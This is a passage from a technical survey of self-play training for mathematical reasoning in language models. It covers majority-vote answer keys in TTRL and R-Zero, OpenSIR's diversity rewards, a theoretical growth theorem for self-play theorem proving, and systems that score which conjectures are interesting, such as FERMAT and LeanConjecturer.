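Zuo and colleagues think this explains why their method works on hard questions. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the answer keys were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. However, if a model is right about 13% of the time, giving every attempt a reward of 0 would make 87% of the rewards correct and teach the model nothing, so the 92% is weaker evidence than the improvement in test scores. That improvement was smaller where the model knew less. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 45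 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest.

More votes don't correct a shared mistake. Suppose a solver answers 83 half of the time and 67 three times in ten, with its other answers scattered. In a vote among ten attempts, 67 still wins about 18% of the time. Among a thousand attempts, 83 would almost always win, whether or not it is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates error due to chance from bias in the model's most common answer. Sampling more answers reduces the error due to chance, but the bias generally can't be detected without outside information.

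Another remedy is to trust only strong majorities, as *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes. This would exclude both sets in the table, but even unanimous answers can be wrong. In an experiment with questions about videos, *Tempo-Zero* (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter model gave the same wrong answer in all eight attempts for 21.3% of questions.

### R-Zero: voting on questions the model wrote

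TTRL's questions at least come from people. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed these as well. They start with two copies of one model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. For each question, the solver makes ten attempts. If p is the share that give the most common answer, and c is the share of the batch that belongs to the same group of similarly worded questions, the challenger earns

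max(0, 1 − 2|p − 1/2| − c).

The challenger's reward, before the deduction for repetition, is highest when exactly half of the solver's attempts agree. The challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those for which three to seven of its ten attempts agree. The solver earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the majority.

Unlike a pass rate in Lean, which measures success, p in this formula measures only agreement among the solver's answers. The first set of answers in the table has p = 1/2, so the question earns the maximum before the deduction, and the solver then trains on it with 83 as the answer key. If nine out of ten later attempts give 83, R-Zero will treat the question as too easy, whether the solver has mastered the skill or learned to repeat a mistake.

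R-Zero nevertheless improved its models for a while. Huang and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks before training. The table shows this model's results over four rounds. The last two columns give the share of keys that a stronger model judged correct.

| Round | Average score | Keys correct, judged by GPT-4o | Keys correct, judged by Gemini |
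|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5% | Not reported | 42.2% |

The judges can be wrong too, and they differ by 14 points in round 3, but both columns fall steadily. One reason is that the questions got harder. According to GPT-4o, the round 1 solver answered 59% of the round 1 questions correctly but only 47% of those from round 3.

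Most of the improvement came in the first round, and by the fourth the model was getting worse. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after one round. Something besides wrong answer keys must contribute to the decline, because this model got worse when about 71% of its keys were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until fewer than half of its keys were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on its own output also makes a model less varied and strengthens its biases. When they made one model play both roles, its keys were less accurate in every round and its score peaked after the first round.

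R-Zero still seems useful as preparation for other training. A model trained with R-Zero and then on problems with human answers scored 2.35 points higher than one trained only on those problems.

### Different words, same mathematics

R-Zero penalizes repetition by comparing the wording of problems. A challenger could ask, "A shop gives a present to every second customer and to every third customer. How many of the first 100 customers get at least one?" This shares few phrases with the question about multiples of 2 or 3, but the calculation is identical. The challenger could fill a batch with such puzzles and receive almost no penalty. This is false diversity, meaning that the problems look varied but exercise the same few skills.

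In *OpenSIR*, Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025) had people label the topics of 50 R-Zero problems and found that the problems were concentrated in a few areas. They also tried R-Zero and Absolute Zero on models that had already received extensive further training, whereas the original experiments had mostly used models without it. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks, including scores for OpenSIR, their own method.

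| Model | Before | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | OpenSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.6% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 29.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.9% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.0% | 50.7% | 51.4% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.8% | 71.8% | 71.1% | 76.2% |

Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so the exact gaps should be read with some caution. But the older methods' weak results fit a finding by Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), which *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes. Self-play without outside data tends to concentrate on a narrow range of possible tasks, and its gains are often limited by what the original model could already sometimes do.

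### OpenSIR and its claim to be open-ended

OpenSIR uses one model as both teacher and student, starting from the question "What is 1+1?". It also takes its answer keys from a majority vote. The teacher's reward is a weighted sum of four scores:

- Solvability is highest when 70% of the student's attempts agree, and 0 when fewer than 50% or more than 90% do.
- Length increases with the average length of the student's solutions, up to a cap.
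- Diversity is the distance between the new problem and the most similar earlier one. OpenSIR measures it with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
- Format checks that the problem has the required layout.

Without the diversity score, the smallest model's average fell from 29.6% to 26.8%, and the number of distinct concepts in its problems fell from 5,914 to 3,328.

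Kwan and colleagues also tested letting the teacher pose problems on which the student agrees less. The problems became harder for GPT-5, which they used as a judge, but many more of the answer keys were wrong.

| Lowest agreement allowed | GPT-5's solve rate | Keys that match GPT-5's answer | Student's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.8% | 70.8% | 29.6% |
| 30% | 81.4% | 52.3% | 27.8% |
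| 10% | 78.3% | 42.3% | 26.0% |

Low agreement in a vote can mean that a problem is hard, ambiguously worded or unanswerable, and the vote doesn't show which. A clear problem can also have a wrong answer key. By the end of training, people judged 47 of 50 problems (94%) to be well posed, while 71% of answer keys matched GPT-5's answer.

Kwan and colleagues call OpenSIR open-ended because it keeps generating new challenges without outside supervision, citing Hughes and colleagues for the idea. It has no fixed list of problems, and its reward changes as the student improves and the collection of earlier problems grows. But each of the four scores has an upper limit, and the model acts only by writing problems and solutions.

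The diversity score can't stay high forever, either. An embedding is a direction in a space with a fixed number of dimensions, and only finitely many directions can all be at least a given distance apart. As problems accumulate, the scores of new ones must eventually approach zero, although the space has room for a great many problems first. In practice, progress stops for some reason well before there are no new mathematical problems left to pose. Kwan and colleagues report that performance levels off after extended training, and suggest that sustaining novelty may require stronger ways to explore.

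### Practising for a target that nobody can check

Test-Time Self-Play, like AlphaProof's test-time training, focuses on one target problem, but it doesn't require knowing whether an answer to that problem is correct. Yoshiyama and colleagues tested it on competitive programming, where a solution is a program that must pass a set of tests.

A proposer reads the target and writes related practice problems. It drafts a program that solves the problem, then rewrites the problem statement to match what the program does and adds test inputs. Running the program gives the correct outputs. The solver earns 1 if its own program passes all the hidden tests, and the proposer earns

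1 − 2|s − 1/2|,

where s is the solver's success rate. The formula has the same shape as R-Zero's, but s measures success against computed outputs and p measures agreement. "Without a verifier", in the paper's subtitle, therefore applies only to the target. The practice problems have a checker.

The targets were problems that Qwen3-8B, the original model, solved at least once in 512 attempts but less than 70% of the time. Practice without any way to check answers to the target raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points. Most of the gain came in the first ten training steps. Targets that the original model had solved in 10% of attempts or fewer showed essentially no gain.

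Majority voting did slightly better than practice when the correct solution was already the model's most common one, but much worse when it was the second most common. When the correct solution ranked third or lower, voting could not find it, but practice still produced some correct solutions. This is because the solver can learn a technique from problems with reliable answers and then apply it to the target.

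Unlike AlphaProof, the system also can't detect when it has solved the target problem, because it has no way to check its answer. People choose how many steps it runs, and it would keep practising even if the solver's first answer were right.

### What a proof checker settles

A conjecturer whose statements are checked in Lean earns nothing for a false one. When the correct answer is instead decided by a vote among the solver's attempts, a challenger can earn full reward for a question that has no answer, if half of the attempts give the same answer. Computing the answer with a program removes most of this risk, but only for questions that a program can settle.

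A proof checker also allows a wider range of problems. Checking by vote or by program requires a final answer to compare, such as a number or an output. That suits contest questions but leaves out most of what mathematicians prove. For example, the claim that there are infinitely many primes has no answer to vote on except "true", which a solver can give without knowing how to prove it.

Neither advantage helps a model choose what to work on. With or without a proof checker, that choice depends on the parts of the reward that don't measure correctness. Even with perfect answer keys, R-Zero's challenger could earn reward for writing another puzzle about customers and presents. Bailey and colleagues' unguided conjecturer collapsed even though Lean checked every proof, and STP, like OpenSIR, needed an extra rule to keep its problems varied.

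## Whether self-play can keep enlarging the set of provable theorems

Bailey and colleagues write that "in principle, nothing bounds" what models can learn through self-play, because the conjecturer and the prover can keep improving together. However, they found that existing methods plateau. There are always more theorems to prove, but whether a prover can keep learning to prove them depends on how the conjecturer gets from known theorems to new ones and how well the prover generalizes.

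### An endless supply of theorems

Even the simplest logical systems have infinitely many theorems, for trivial reasons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* gives what it calls the silliest example, which starts with 10 theorems, joins every pair with "and", and then repeats the process on the results. Counting repeats, the number of theorems goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, 100 million and 10 quadrillion. Each theorem in the last group is 16 of the original theorems, with some repeated, joined by "and", so it adds nothing to them.

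An endless supply of theorems doesn't guarantee difficulty. Propositional logic, which deals only with connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", has infinitely many theorems, but a short program can settle any of its statements by trying every combination of true and false for the variables.

Arithmetic is harder, because no program can correctly decide for every statement whether it is provable. So any prover that always stops, with or without a proof, misses infinitely many theorems. If it missed only finitely many, a programmer could list them, and the prover and the list together would decide provability. Hard theorems therefore never run out, but a conjecturer may not find the ones just beyond the prover's reach, and perhaps no one would want them proved.

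### Theorems as points on a graph

Chen and Li, in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, work out conditions under which self-play would keep succeeding. They treat theorems as the points of a graph and count a theorem as provable if the prover's pass rate on it is at least some fixed p, such as 1/2. Let s(x, f) be the pass rate of prover f on theorem x. An edge can join theorems x and y only if

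|s(x, f) − s(y, f)| ≤ p/2 for every prover f in the class,

where the class might contain every prover that training could make out of a given language model. An edge therefore means that two theorems are about equally hard for all these provers. It doesn't mean that one follows from the other.

The conjecturer takes a random walk on this graph. Given a theorem, it returns a randomly chosen neighbour. This simplifies the conjecturer of Dong and Ma, which also reads a proof and a lemma. Each round has three steps:

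1. The prover trains on a curriculum of theorems with known proofs.
2. The conjecturer replaces each theorem with a random neighbour.
3. The prover attempts the new theorems. Those with a pass rate below p/2 drop out, and the rest, with their proofs, become the next curriculum.

Suppose p is 1/2. If the prover succeeds on a theorem half of the time, it must succeed on each neighbour at least a quarter of the time, so a few attempts should produce a proof. But the pass rate could be 0 on theorems two edges away. The conjecturer therefore can't safely move on to those theorems until training has raised the prover's pass rates on the neighbours to 1/2.

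### The growth theorem

The result needs five assumptions:

- Start: there is a supply of theorems with known proofs.
- Training: given enough examples from any curriculum with known proofs, the prover reaches a pass rate of at least p on all but a small share ε of that curriculum.
- Continuity: neighbouring theorems are about equally hard, in the sense above.
- Access: the conjecturer can find the neighbours of any theorem.
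- Expansion: the graph is infinite and connected, each theorem has finitely many neighbours, and every finite set of theorems has enough edges leaving it.

For a conjecturer that chooses all neighbours with equal probability, "enough" means that some number κ satisfies

(total number of neighbours of the theorems in A) ≤ κ · (number of edges leaving A)

for every finite set A. The total counts each theorem's neighbours separately, including those inside A. However large the set grows, at least 1/κ of the steps that the conjecturer could take from it lead outside.

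Under these assumptions, the number of provable theorems after t rounds is, with high probability, at least

C · ((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²ᵗ,

where C depends on ε and the starting curriculum. This grows exponentially if ε is less than 1/(2κ²).

The proof is easiest to follow when every theorem has the same number of neighbours. It tracks the chance that two independent draws from the curriculum give the same theorem. If 1,000 theorems are equally likely, the chance is 1/1,000, so a small chance means a wide curriculum. Each step of the walk multiplies this chance by at most (1 − 1/(2κ²))², because the expansion condition keeps the walk from staying long in any finite region. Dropping the theorems that the prover fails narrows the curriculum, raising the chance by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε)². If the walk widens the curriculum faster than the failures narrow it, the prover must prove more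 and more theorems to keep its pass rates up.

### A tree and a line

The same theorems can satisfy or fail the expansion condition, depending on which neighbours the conjecturer can write. Take the sums 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3, 3 + 1 = 4 and so on, and label each by its first number. Suppose that in both graphs below, neighbouring sums are close enough in difficulty to have an edge.

In the tree, edges join each n to 2n and 2n + 1. Sum 1 leads to 2 and 3, sum 2 to 4 and 5, and sum 3 to 6 and 7. The set {1, 2, 3} has 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 neighbours in total, and four edges leave it. In general, a set of m sums has 3m neighbours in total, or one fewer if it includes sum 1. A tree has no loops, so at most m − 1 edges lie inside the set, and each accounts for two of the neighbours. At least 3m − 1 − 2(m − 1) = m + 1 edges therefore leave the set. This is always more than a third of the total, so the condition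 holds with κ = 3.

In the line, edges join each n only to n − 1 and n + 1. The neighbour counts of the first m sums add up to 2m − 1, but only one edge leaves the set, from m to m + 1. That edge is 1/(2m − 1) of the total, or 1/19 for m = 10 and 1/1,999 for m = 1,000, so no fixed κ works for every m.

A conjecturer that starts at sum 1 on the line typically moves about 10 places in 100 rounds, because it keeps turning back. In the tree, two of the three edges at almost every sum lead further down, so after 100 rounds the conjecturer is about 33 levels below the start, on a level with more than eight billion sums. If the condition fails, fast growth is no longer guaranteed, but it is still possible, since a prover might learn to add 1 to any number from a few examples.

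Chen and Li give an example of a graph that is closer to the line, built from powers in a cyclic group. In a small case, the powers of 4 leave remainders 4, 5, 9, 3 and 1 on division by 11, and then repeat. Each theorem states that some power of 4 leaves a given remainder, and the exponent is its proof. The remainder 9 has exponent 3. Multiplying 9 by 4 gives 36, which leaves remainder 3, so the exponent for 3 is 4. Anyone who can prove one of these theorems can prove the next by adding 1 to the exponent, so neighbours are plausibly equally hard. But the graph is a ring, and no edges leave it. For suitable groups of enormous size, finding the exponent for an arbitrary element is thought to be very hard, and a conjecturer that moves one place at a time would need an enormous number of rounds to reach that element.

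### How much the guarantee depends on training

For the tree, 1/(2κ²) is 1/18, or about 5.6%. The guarantee depends heavily on how close ε is to this limit. The last column of the table gives the worst-case number of starting theorems needed for one to survive 100 rounds.

| Share of each curriculum not learned (ε) | Growth of the guaranteed number in 100 rounds | Starting theorems per survivor |
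|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 12,000-fold | 2.7 |
| 5% | About 3-fold | 170 |
| 6% | None | 490 |

At 5%, the growth is still exponential, but the number of starting theorems needed grows much faster than the guaranteed number of provable theorems.

The training assumption also has to hold in every round, so the number of examples that achieves a given accuracy in round 1 must also achieve it in round 100, even if the curriculum by then covers billions of theorems. The exponential growth therefore comes from the prover generalizing to theorems it has never seen. Chen and Li support this assumption with standard learning theory, but they have to suppose that some prover in the class can prove every theorem in the graph. No prover that always stops can do this if the graph contains all the theorems of arithmetic, but the supposition is reasonable for a narrower graph, such as the sums above.

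A broad class of provers is more likely to contain one that can prove everything, but it also tends to make the continuity assumption harder to satisfy, because it leaves fewer edges for the conjecturer to follow. An edge requires two theorems to be about equally hard for every prover in the class, so a single prover that has memorized a proof of the first and can't prove the second removes the edge.

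Finally, the theorem requires an infinite graph, but a language model can read only a limited amount of text. The number of statements short enough for it to read is enormous but finite, so for any fixed model the exponential growth would eventually have to stop.

### Equal size, different reach

In the tree example, sums of the form n + 1 could satisfy the guarantee on their own, so the prover would have an exponentially growing list of theorems but only one technique. Chen and Li recognize this problem and give increasingly complex arithmetic exercises as an example. They propose also measuring a prover's reach, which is the number of theorems within τ edges of one it can prove, where τ is a small whole number. They interpret τ as the number of reasoning steps the prover could take to reduce a new theorem to one it can already prove.

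Their illustration shows two provers that can each prove six theorems in a graph with two clusters. One prover's theorems all lie in the left cluster, while the other's are spread across both. With τ = 1, the second prover has a much greater reach.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each cluster contains 10 theorems, all joined to one another, and ignore the few edges between clusters. Six known theorems have a reach of 10 if they are all in one cluster, and 20 if they are split evenly between two.

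Counting a prover's reach directly would be impractical on a large graph, so the paper estimates it from the curriculum. Let D be the curriculum, written as a list of probabilities, and let P be the table of probabilities for one step of the walk. The diversity of D is

Div(D) = 1 / Σₓ [(D Pᵗᵃᵘ)(x)² / π(x)],

where "tau" stands for τ, (D Pᵗᵃᵘ)(x) is the probability of being at theorem x after τ steps from D, and π(x) is the share of time that a very long walk spends there. When every theorem has the same number of neighbours, this again comes down to the chance that two draws coincide, now measured after τ further steps. A prover that has learned the whole curriculum has a reach of at least 1 divided by that chance. In the example with two clusters, this gives 9.9 for the first prover and 19.4 for the second, close to the true values.

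The improved conjecturer uses the same idea to choose its next step. It estimates where a walk of τ steps from each neighbour of the current theorem would probably end. It then sets each neighbour's probability of being chosen so that these destinations overlap as little as possible. Neighbours in the same cluster mostly lead to the same places, so they share a small probability, and a neighbour in another cluster gets a large one.

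Suppose each cluster has 100 theorems, all connected to one another, and each theorem also has one edge to each of three other clusters. An ordinary random walk leaves its cluster with probability 3/102, or about 3% per step. With τ = 1, the improved conjecturer leaves about three-quarters of the time. Chen and Li prove that the improved conjecturer spreads faster on highly regular graphs of this kind and think it would also do so on other clustered graphs, but they report no experiments.

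However, reach is still a count. In the tree of sums, every finite set has many theorems nearby, so a prover that can only add 1 would also score well. The measure helps when theorems form clusters that correspond to different ideas. In a related proposal, summarized in *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), Bengio and Malkin (2024) also value closeness to many provable statements, but add that valuable mathematics should have a short description.

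### Whether the growth happens where people want it

In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that the mathematics people value expands as fast as the tree. They model this mathematics as a grid with a fixed number of dimensions, and formal mathematics as a whole as strings of symbols. The number of grid points within distance r grows only as a power of r, while the number of strings of length r grows exponentially. Like the line, a grid fails the expansion condition because a large enough block has few edges leaving it for its size.

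Their evidence comes from about 464,000 definitions and theorems in Mathlib. Some entries build on hundreds of layers of earlier ones, but the typical entry is about as long in deep layers as in shallow ones. If every reference is expanded into basic symbols, the length roughly doubles with each layer, and the longest entry reaches about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. This pattern fits their grid model, in which a few well-chosen names shorten a great many expressions, but not the versions of the string model they studied.

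This evidence is indirect because it concerns a different graph from Chen and Li's, where edges depend on how hard theorems are for provers. But if the mathematics that people value also grows slowly in their graph, a prover whose knowledge grows exponentially would have to spend most of its effort on other mathematics.

### What the plateaus can test

Bailey and colleagues measured their plateaus on 3,323 chosen theorems, whereas the growth theorem is about everything the prover can prove, so they can both be right. For example, in the version of SGS whose conjecturer received no target, the prover's knowledge may have kept growing in a part of the graph with few targets.

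Other researchers report similar limits outside formal proof. *SPICE* (2025) finds that most self-play methods improve language models at first but soon stall, and that basing the problems on a large collection of documents keeps the models improving. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that a verifier's accuracy limits how far a model can improve. Lean largely removes that limit, but provers trained with it still plateau. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-play needs a steady supply of new information that the model can learn. The growth theorem assumes such a supply, because its training and expansion conditions together ensure that every round brings new theorems and that the prover learns nearly all of them.

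The experiments also differ from the model in how they generate conjectures. In the model, each round starts from the theorems proved in the last one, so the conjecturer can move steadily away from where it began. STP's conjecturer starts from theorems in a fixed dataset, and SGS's starts from unsolved targets. Their conjecturers also change with training, and so can collapse, while the model's follows a fixed rule. Chen and Li list their conjecturer's inability to adapt as a limitation, and add that it cannot combine two theorems, for example by using "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" to conjecture "X implies Z".

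A closer test would feed a conjecturer its own newly proved statements for many rounds and record how much of each curriculum the prover learns and how often it can then prove statements one step further. If either measure fell steadily, the training or continuity assumption would be failing. If neither fell but the prover solved no new targets, the set of provable theorems would probably be growing, but not toward the theorems people had asked for.

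## Judging which theorems are interesting when there is no target

A prover that moves away from the theorems people asked for may still find others they would want. This depends on how it chooses among true statements, since most of them are worthless. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon described the "British Museum algorithm", which lists every derivation from the axioms. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?*, this algorithm produces almost nothing that anyone would call mathematics.

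A system without a target therefore needs a way to score how much a statement is worth stating or proving, apart from whether it is true. This score must measure more than the statement's usefulness as practice, which is all that "interesting" means for AlphaProof's matchmaker.

### Hand-written scores

The earliest systems used handwritten rules. In 1976 Douglas Lenat's AM (Automated Mathematician) explored elementary set theory and number theory with 243 such rules, as Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) recount in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*. The rules rated a concept by criteria such as how many examples it had or whether it was linked to highly rated concepts. AM explored the best-rated concepts further, which led it to rediscover the prime numbers.

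Lenat found that the rules he had written for AM with set theory in mind became less and less useful for scoring the concepts it built later, and AM could not write new rules. His next system, EURISKO, treated rules as concepts, so it could rate and modify them. For instance, if a rule had often led to interesting concepts, EURISKO could make a more specialized version of it.

Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti (1988) proposed conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It kept a conjecture only if its earlier ones did not imply it. For example, if Graffiti had already conjectured that one quantity is never larger than a second, and the second never larger than a third, it would discard the conjecture that the first is never larger than the third. This rule prevents one kind of redundancy, but a pointless conjecture unrelated to the earlier ones can still pass.

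HR, which Simon Colton and colleagues described in 2000, built new concepts from old ones with a small set of production rules. Its score for interest combined several measures, including novelty, surprisingness and comprehensibility. Tsoukalas and colleagues' system, FERMAT, extends this design and replaces the hand-written score with one that a language model helps to write.

### How FERMAT builds a theory

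FERMAT stores its current theory as a graph of definitions, conjectures and theorems, with links that record how it made each one. At every step it can form a definition or a conjecture, or try to prove or disprove an existing conjecture. In number theory it sends conjectures to Z3, an automatic prover that needs no training.

Nine rules produce definitions. Three of them are enough to reach the prime numbers from a theory that contains divisibility, equality and the number 2. One possible route is:

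1. The rule Size turns "k divides n" into a function that counts the divisors of n.
2. The rule Specialize turns "a = b" into "a = 2".
3. The rule Compose combines the two results into "the number of divisors of n is 2", which is true of exactly the primes.

Four more rules produce conjectures that one definition implies another, that two definitions are equivalent, that nothing satisfies a definition, or that only the members of a finite list satisfy it. The last rule could produce "the only even prime is 2".

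The rules can combine almost anything, so most of what they produce is dull. FERMAT uses an interestingness score to decide which concepts to develop. Tsoukalas and colleagues first tried five measures adapted from HR. The table shows their values for the primes, assuming that FERMAT reached the primes by the route above and has tested the numbers from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Definition | Score for the primes |
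|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Share of tested cases that are examples | 4/10 |
| Comprehensibility | 1 divided by the number of construction steps | 1/3 |
| Parsimony | 1 divided by the number of variables | 1 |
| Productivity | Share of the theory built from the concept | 0 when the concept is new |
| Novelty | Share of the theory with exactly the same examples | Low, unless the theory has another definition of the primes |

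As written, the novelty formula gives duplicates the highest scores, which may be one reason it worked no better than choosing at random. Productivity is 0 for every new concept, so FERMAT can't use it to choose between them.

### Evolving a score

Tsoukalas and colleagues then searched for a better score automatically. A candidate score is a short Python program that takes a concept and the current theory and returns a number. To test each program, they used it to guide FERMAT's exploration in 60-second runs and counted how many items on a list FERMAT rediscovered. For number theory, the list has 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook.

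In EvoAbstract, GPT-4o-mini reads some of the best programs so far and writes new ones. The search runs for 64 rounds, with four separate populations so that the programs don't all become alike. Every eight rounds, the model also picks out useful subroutines from the best programs, and these go into a library for later programs to use. Without this library, EvoAbstract is a simplified version of the earlier method FunSearch.

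The table gives the average number of listed items that FERMAT rediscovered per exploration. The last column is for a finite field, a system of 27 elements with its own addition and multiplication. The list for this field has 67 items.

| Score that guides FERMAT | Starting from zero, successor and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic | Field with 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
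| Comprehensibility, the best HR measure | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Best of 64 programs that GPT-4o wrote without evolution | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Evolution made a large difference in the last two columns and a small one in the first. The library of subroutines made little difference. EvoAbstract's lead in basic arithmetic is well within the variation between its four runs (standard deviation 10.5), and it finished behind FunSearch in the other two tests. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest that the library speeds up the search at first but then locks it into familiar patterns.

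When FERMAT started from zero, successor and equality, it produced addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts divisors. When it started from basic arithmetic, it also produced powers and primes. In the finite field, it found the operation of adding an element to itself three times, but not the theorem that the result is always 0.

Even the best scores had obvious faults. One rated equality so highly that FERMAT filled its theory with redundant or empty statements. GPT-4o's unevolved programs tended to overrate irrelevant early concepts, and building on these led further away from the list. When FERMAT did discover the primes, its theory was usually already so large that it rarely did anything useful with them.

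FERMAT explores without a target theorem, but the search for a score uses the textbook list as its target. A new theorem gets no points if it isn't on the list, however interesting mathematicians would find it, and an exploration can get at most 180 points in number theory. Tsoukalas and colleagues also evolved and tested each score on the same list, so their results can't show whether a score that works in number theory would work in an unfamiliar subject.

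### LeanConjecturer's three filters

Other systems don't score how interesting conjectures are and only remove those that are clearly not worth keeping. LeanConjecturer (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenAI's o3 model a file from Mathlib and asks for as many similar but not identical theorems as possible. The model writes only the statements. A separate program copies the definitions and settings they need from the original file, because models often invent these.

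Each conjecture then has to pass three tests:

- Lean must accept it as a well-formed statement.
- Lean's `exact?` command, which searches for a known theorem that proves a statement immediately, must find nothing in Mathlib or among the earlier conjectures.
- Lean's `aesop` command, which proves routine statements automatically, must fail.

From 40 Mathlib files, o3 wrote 12,289 conjectures. Of these, 10,950 were well formed, 4,130 of those were also new, and `aesop` could not prove 3,776 of the new ones. Each round starts from the well-formed, new conjectures of the previous round, including those `aesop` can prove, for up to 15 rounds. Twenty-five of the 40 files were still producing new conjectures in the 15th round. One file with a single theorem about commutators led to 412 conjectures, of which 108 were well formed and could not be proved by `aesop`.

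A conjecture can pass all three tests because it is false, since neither command will find a proof of a false statement. Onda and colleagues therefore used a separate prover to confirm a collection of theorems in topology. These concern three weaker versions of an open set, a set that contains some space around each of its points. Every set has an interior, its largest open subset, and a closure, which adds the points on its boundary. A set is:

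- semi-open if it lies inside the closure of its interior
- pre-open if it lies inside the interior of its closure
- alpha-open if it lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior.

For example, the set of all numbers between −1 and 1 except 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on is not open, because it contains 0 but is missing points arbitrarily close to 0. It is alpha-open, because taking the closure of its interior restores the missing points.

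One of the proved theorems connects two of these notions by showing that the closure of a pre-open set is semi-open. Another is that if a set is pre-open, then so is its interior. This is true but pointless, because the interior of any set is open and every open set is pre-open, so the assumption is unnecessary. The guide in SGS penalizes unnecessary assumptions, but LeanConjecturer has no such check.

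### What the Conjecturing-Proving Loop found

Kasaura, Onda and colleagues (2025), much the same team, took this further in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* with the Conjecturing-Proving Loop, which keeps a growing library of theorems. In each round, o3 reads the library and writes conjectures, and `exact?` removes those that follow immediately from known results. The model then tries to prove each remaining conjecture in up to 16 attempts, using Lean's error messages. The loop adds successful proofs to the library, so the model can use them in later rounds without any change to its parameters.

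A simpler loop has the model write a theorem and its proof together. This favours easy theorems. Let s(T) be the probability that the model states theorem T, and r(T) the probability that one attempt at a proof succeeds. The simple loop produces T in proportion to

s(T) · r(T),

whereas the Conjecturing-Proving Loop, with N attempts per conjecture, produces it in proportion to

s(T) · (1 − (1 − r(T))ᴺ).

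Suppose the model states an easy theorem and a hard one equally often, and proves the easy one in 90% of attempts and the hard one in 2%. The simple loop will find the easy theorem 45 times as often. With 16 attempts per conjecture, the model has a 28% chance of proving the hard theorem, and the ratio falls to less than 4. However, the loop also makes up to 16 attempts at each conjecture it never proves.

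Kasaura and colleagues tested whether the loop would find Olav Njåstad's 1965 result that the intersection of two alpha-open sets is alpha-open. This is the hardest step in showing that alpha-open sets obey the same basic laws as open sets. The starting library contained only the definitions of the three kinds of set, named P1, P2 and P3 so that the model would not recognize them.

Each method had 20 runs of 14 million tokens. The simple loop averaged 328 theorems per run but never found Njåstad's theorem. The Conjecturing-Proving Loop averaged 106 and found it in five runs. If those five successes had been distributed at random among all 40 runs, there would have been about a 2% chance of all five being Conjecturing-Proving Loop runs.

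The library helped o3 prove the theorem, even though the published proof cites nothing from it. When Kasaura and colleagues gave o3 the theorem again, it succeeded in 7 of 80 tries with the library built up before the discovery and in none of 80 without a library. When they asked for a proof in English, all 16 responses stated that the theorem was false. The model apparently learned a way of arguing from the library's earlier proofs. Kasaura and colleagues chose o3 because it was the newest model when they began, and did not use GPT-5 because it was already too good at these problems for the test to be informative.

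The loop found an important theorem, Njåstad's result, but had no way to identify it as important. It stored the theorem alongside about a hundred others, and the researchers could pick it out only because they were looking for it.

### Compression as interest

Another approach is to ask how much a theorem shortens the rest of mathematics. Bengio and Malkin's proposal, that valuable mathematics has a short description and lies close to many provable statements, is of this kind. For example,

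1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

is a short statement from which infinitely many others follow by substituting a number for n. The statement 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 is equally true and about as short, but much less follows from it.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* turns a form of this idea into a number. If u proofs use a theorem, with u at least 1, the saving from stating it once is

(u − 1) · (length of its proof) − (length of its statement).

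Suppose the formula for the sum takes 20 symbols to state and 150 to prove, and eight later proofs need it. Repeating the argument each time would take 8 × 150 = 1,200 symbols. Stating and proving the formula once takes 170, a saving of 1,030. If only one proof needs it, stating it separately wastes 20 symbols.

This measure rewards a good reformulation, which may contain no new fact but simplify many proofs. However, nobody knows u when a theorem is new, which is a drawback for an exploring system. A simpler measure, which STP's elegance filter uses, divides the length of the proof by the length of the statement. This ratio is available as soon as the theorem is proved, but it can be high for a routine theorem and low for an important one. "The millionth prime is 15,485,863" is a short statement with a very long and routine proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes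 takes only a few lines.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* also proposes that a system should justify the results it selects, for instance by showing how much they shorten other proofs. None of these proposals by itself shows that the measure picks out the theorems mathematicians think matter.

### Predicting which theorems mathematicians single out

Silvère Gangloff of the University of Ostrava tested this agreement in November 2026. He couldn't observe how interesting mathematicians find a theorem, so he looked at which ones they choose to highlight. His main data are the 237,115 theorems in Mathlib that people wrote by hand. He gave them three separate labels:

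- Marked: the notes at the top of the theorem's file list it among the main results. This applies to 3,205 theorems.
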